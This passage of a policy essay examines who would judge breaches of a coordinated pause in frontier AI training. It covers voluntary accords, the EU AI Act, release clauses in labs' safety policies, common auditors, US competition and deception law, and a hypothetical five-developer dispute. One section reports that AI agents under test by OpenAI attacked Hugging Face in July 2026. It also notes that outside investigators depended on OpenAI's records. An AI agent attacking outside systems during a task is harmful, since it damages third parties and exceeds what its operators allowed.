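- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review its compliance with the Accord.

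A company with no auditor on 1 January will plainly have missed a deadline. But a company whose committee hasn't met by February can say that it aimed to meet by then, and a company that writes its own minimum standards can set them wherever it likes.

Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Officials can question the companies, but the Accord gives them no power to declare a breach. Earlier pledges show how easily this kind of commitment can lapse. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 companies for *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* whether they would keep their safety pledges to the Biden administration. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined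 to comment. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether a company that stayed silent had withdrawn.

### The European Union's judge

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply in Europe the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission decides whether they have done so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and tell a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine and challenge the fine in court.

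These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that sets out one way to meet them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission checks whether the signatories follow it. A signatory that departs from the code can still comply with the Act, but it has to show how, as Meta has had to from the start. The Commission may therefore have to make two findings, one about the code and one about the Act.

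Under the Accord, an auditor's report that a company's controls had failed would go to the company's directors, and in Europe the Commission could demand to see it. But the Commission judges each company only against the law, and the Act doesn't require a company to stop training because a rival has stopped. A company could therefore break a promise to pause and still meet every duty the Commission enforces.

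### Release clauses

Some developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards in response to a rival's actions. A company that uses such a release clause decides on its own whether the rival has done what the clause describes.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards for dangerous capabilities if another developer produces a model with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. An internal group advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision. The clause doesn't give the rival a chance to answer.

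That omission could cause mistakes, because developers keep some safeguards secret. A filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon is harder to evade if attackers don't know how it works. OpenAI could therefore conclude that a rival has no filter when the filter is only hidden. Asking the rival confidentially might prevent this mistake. The duty to keep stronger safeguards than the rival limits the damage, but the standard then depends on the least careful company. If three developers had this clause and a fourth abandoned most of its safeguards, all three could lower theirs to just above the fourth's.

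Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise a pause if the company could not make a model safe enough. The version that took effect in February 2026 makes delay depend on whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. A rival could therefore free Anthropic from having to delay by catching up in capability, without doing anything wrong. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead, although it can't see its rivals' unreleased models. If two developers with equally capable models both follow this rule, neither has to delay.

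*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines an essay that Anthropic published in June 2026. In it, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". This is a prediction, and Anthropic owes nothing until its rivals act. Anthropic would also decide whether the evidence about its rivals was good enough. If every developer made the same statement, they could all keep training indefinitely without breaking a promise. One solution would be for each to sign a contract that takes effect only when all of them have signed, so that nobody has to go first.

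The essay acknowledges that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic has since slowed down somewhat without waiting for other developers. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it moved the start of its next model's main training from November 2026 to January 2027 and will wait longer if its security and safety work isn't ready. Anthropic will decide whether that work is ready, and no rival could complain if Anthropic were wrong.

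### Four versions of a coordinated pause

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett tried to answer the question of who decides whether a commitment has been broken. They suggested that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone design a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and on similar models, and the other developers would stop similar work too. They would all resume once someone had analysed the danger and adequate safeguards were in place.

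A failed test isn't a breach, because a developer may discover a dangerous capability despite doing everything right. The breach comes if a developer skips the tests, hides the result or carries on working. The proposal has four versions:

| Version | Who starts the pause | Who checks compliance | Who lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
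| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model fails, by notifying the others | The other developers, with an arbitrator for disputes | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | The regulator, after a failed test | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

In the voluntary version, any developer can avoid a pause by ignoring the pressure to stop. A pausing agreement adds penalties, and a third party runs the tests, but the developer whose model failed still has to tell the others, so it can prevent a pause by staying silent. If the developers had to agree unanimously to resume, a company that had fallen behind could keep the others from resuming. Alaga and Schuett add that a developer might accept the penalty and carry on.

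Proponents of a mutual auditor think it comes close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which tells the others directly when a model fails. A developer could still obstruct the auditor by restricting its access, so the contract should treat a refusal of access as a breach in itself.

One failure stops everyone, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of developers, as it did with the number of yearly checks in the fishery. With five safe models and a 5 percent error rate, a round of tests has a 23 percent chance of halting them all for no reason. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they don't specify the level. They warn that if each developer chose its own auditor, a company that was behind might pick the strictest one it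 could find in order to trigger a pause and catch up.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, revived the idea of coordination in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his three-step plan, which he says is not a halt to training. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

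Independent **embedded evaluators** would work inside each company and check whether it follows its stated practices. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. The evaluators could raise an alarm but not stop a training run, and the company could obstruct them by limiting what they see. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not delivered all the access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

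**Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The law firm Holland & Knight describes one version, in which a developer whose model could, for example, exploit software flaws at a certain rate would need specified safety certificates before continuing. Whoever issued the certificates would in effect decide when work could resume. Any developer could stay out of the agreement, and the US government could block much of it by refusing to relax competition law.

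The democracies would then seek global coordination through agreements with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One is a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. The article objects that satellites can count missiles but cannot measure a rate of self-improvement. At this stage, governments would have to decide whether an agreement had been broken, and either side could refuse to let the other inspect its companies.

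In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei moved further towards having a public authority judge breaches. According to Mynavi News, he wants authorities to be able to stop the training or use of a model that poses unacceptable risks. He also proposes that a developer wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and that an agency be able to extend the wait. Under this plan, a developer that ignored an order to stop would be breaking the law, and its rivals would not have to judge it.

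### Who investigated the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Four groups helped establish what had happened.

Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. OpenAI investigated, as did METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from AI. They published their reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI held the records of its agents' actions, and neither non-profit could legally demand them, so the non-profits' work depended on what OpenAI let them see.

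The facts came out because the attack had a victim outside OpenAI, and because OpenAI admitted its part. A developer that broke a pause with a secret training run might leave no victim to notice it, and would have less reason to confess if it faced a large penalty. Embedded evaluators could help because they would already be on site and would not need to be invited in after a breach.

The evaluators' independence will still matter. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, receives some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It also alleges that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. The magazine opposes Amodei's plan, and neither claim would prove that an evaluator had slanted a finding. But an evaluator that depended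 on one developer for a contract of that size would find it hard to accuse it of a breach.

### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification, including bare agreements among competitors to limit output. A pause could look like one of these, since rivals would be agreeing not to make better products.

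A good motive may not make the agreement legal. Felstead cites the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against a society of engineers that banned its members from bidding on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court said Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a developer could spend years finding out, while facing claims for triple damages from private plaintiffs and separate cases from the states.

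The risk grows when competitors also judge and punish one another. In the 1930s an American guild of dress designers refused to supply shops that sold copies of its members' designs, and set up its own tribunals to decide which dresses were copies. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, citing these "extra-judicial tribunals" among its objections. In 1963 the Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct lines to a dealer without telling him why or letting him respond. The Exchange had legal authority to regulate its members, but the Court held that this did not excuse denying the dealer a hearing. A fair procedure can therefore help self-regulators that have some backing in law, but it probably won't protect competitors that have none.

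Felstead points out that notification, verification and penalties make a pause work, but also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend than a pact among the developers, but one company's failed test would still stop the others from working. Penalties could also be hard to collect, because courts generally refuse to enforce an illegal agreement, and a developer caught breaking a pause could argue that the pause was unlawful.

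European competition law carries a similar risk. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* describes how the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they had worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers should make any common safety standard a minimum that each of them remains free to exceed.

### Possible safe harbours

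American officials disagree about how much new protection developers need. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Former Justice Department competition chief Jonathan Kanter argued that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reported that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver for its safety talks with the other two companies. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked for a broad exemption to slow development together. These last two positions are compatible, because sharing a warning is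 much less risky than agreeing to stop work.

The available safe harbours mostly protect the sharing of warnings:

- **Guidance.** The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors in December 2024. aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, notes that they asked for views on a replacement in 2026 but had not issued one when the consultation closed. A 2014 statement says that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development.
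- **Advance review.** Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable letter reduces the risk, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states.
- **A narrow exemption.** In September Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed to protect the sharing of information about loss of control over AI, cyber or biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. One developer could then warn another, but the proposal as reported would not let them jointly punish a third.
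- **A legal duty to pause.** Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. It is also the hardest to obtain, since Congress would have to pass it.

### A broken pledge as deception

The National Law Review says that failing to keep a voluntary commitment has no legal consequence. That is true of the Accord itself, but a company may still break the law by misleading people about whether it has kept its commitments. To act against a deceptive business practice, the FTC generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices.

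In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges over its tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser. One charge was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the advertising industry's voluntary code.

A similar case against an AI developer would depend on the developer's exact words. The statement "An independent auditor has tested our controls" is either true or false, but a company that writes "We believe each company should implement" controls has claimed almost nothing about what it has done. A case over a broken promise would be harder still, because a company can change its mind honestly. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had never meant to keep the promise, or had kept advertising a pause after secretly ending it.

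California has made part of this simpler. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But companies still choose much of what goes into their frameworks. The blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. If a company leaves its promise to pause out of the legal document, breaking that promise may not violate this part of the law.

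The threat of legal action can also make promises vaguer, because a lawyer who fears a deception case will prefer "will aim to" over "will". Even a successful case would not fully replace a finding under an agreement, because the FTC would decide, probably years later, whether a company had misled the public, not whether its rivals were free to resume training.

*Incumbent Advantage*, by aicentral, reports that an FTC investigation made public on 30 September concerns how companies disclose incidents and contain their models, and that the FTC also plans to demand evidence from the evaluator METR. A developer may be less candid with an outside evaluator if a regulator can obtain the evaluator's notes. The FTC also enforces competition law, so it could in principle bring one case against a developer for joining a pause and another for lying about keeping to it.

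### Five developers and one accusation

Suppose five developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Fir, agree to train no new frontier models for 90 days. On day 20, Birch accuses Alder of continuing to train. An engineer who has moved from Alder to Birch says Alder is training a model on a group of chips that is supposedly answering customers' questions. Alder denies it. Training a model and answering questions look alike from outside the data centre.

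Delay could be valuable to Alder. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every four months. If Alder's secret work kept up that pace while the others stood still, its lead after d days would be a factor of about

2^(d/120)

That is 3 percent after 5 days and 41 percent after 60. One secret project would probably progress more slowly than the whole industry, but a judge who took two months to decide would still let Alder gain most of what it could by cheating.

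#### Each rival decides for itself

Birch could decide at once and resume training the next day. It would need no access to Alder's secrets, and a company acting alone runs less legal risk than a group acting together. But Birch gains from believing the accusation, because a finding against Alder frees Birch to train. A false finding is also more likely when any one of several judges can act alone, as with the fishing states. The first company to resume training after a false finding would commit a real violation, which the others could then cite.

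#### The other four decide together

A joint decision would correct some individual mistakes, but all four judges compete with Alder. They might find it in breach to escape the pause, or to keep its next model off the market. To judge the case properly, they would also have to see its internal records, which could reveal how it trains its models.

A rival in this position can abuse it. In the 1970s, an American engineering society issued a letter implying that a new safety device for boilers was unsafe. An executive of a competing manufacturer had helped draft both the letter and the inquiry that prompted it. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. The developers could exclude Birch, as the accuser, but Cedar, Elm and Fir would still be Alder's competitors. This is probably the most dangerous of the four arrangements under competition law, especially if Alder's competitors also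 impose the penalty.

Elon Musk has suggested that competitors review one another's models before release, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. This could be a good way to find security flaws, since rivals have the expertise and a strong incentive to find them. But their commercial interest makes them much less suitable for deciding whether a competitor broke a promise.

#### A common auditor decides

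Within a day or two, an auditor with staff already inside Alder could inspect the records of what the chips were doing. It would see Alder's secrets but could tell the others only whether forbidden training took place and how much. Who pays the auditor matters because it could lose Alder's business over a finding. It would then lose a fifth of its income from the arrangement if all five developers paid equal fees, but all of it if Alder alone had hired it.

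The auditor may also find that the text is unclear. Suppose the chips were only producing millions of practice problems for a model that Alder plans to train on day 91. The auditor can establish that, but someone still has to decide whether preparation counts as training. The contracts could send that question to an arbitrator with no client among the five.

#### A public authority decides

A regulator with a clear mandate could demand Alder's records, protect its secrets and punish it without relying on its rivals to do so. This is the safest arrangement under competition law, but it may be slow, particularly if the regulator has to hire experts after the complaint arrives. Governments also have favourites, and an official may be gentle with a company that supplies the army or harsh with one that has criticised the president. The American authorities have no general power to police a voluntary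 pause in this way.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Such a body might have more expertise than a new regulator, but it would need independent funding and government backing to avoid the problems of both the auditor and the competitors' tribunal.

| Who decides | Speed | Bias | Alder's secrets | Legality in the United States |
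|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rival | Immediate | High, since a finding frees the judge to train | Safe, but the evidence is poor | Lower risk if each truly acts alone |
| The other four | Days to weeks | High, since all compete with Alder | Exposed to competitors | Highest risk |
| Common auditor | Days, if already inside | Moderate, depending on who pays | Safe if reports are short | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
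| Public authority | Weeks to years | Less commercial, more political | Safe if the law protects them | Lowest risk, but needs a new law |

#### A combined procedure

The developers would do best to let an auditor establish the facts and a public authority rule on them. Birch would send its complaint to the auditor on day 20 without telling the other three. By day 23 the auditor would have inspected the records and heard Alder's explanation. If the auditor found signs of forbidden training, Alder would have to stop the training and temporarily seal the new model so that nobody could use or copy it.

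The authority would then have until day 37 to rule, with Birch, Cedar, Elm and Fir still bound by the pause. If it found a breach, the authority could keep the model sealed for twice as long as Alder had spent training it. If it cleared Alder, Birch would pay the costs of the inquiry unless Birch had acted in good faith. Until a law creates such an authority, an arbitrator could take its place under each developer's separate contract with the auditor. The developers would first need to ask the Justice Department whether it would sue.
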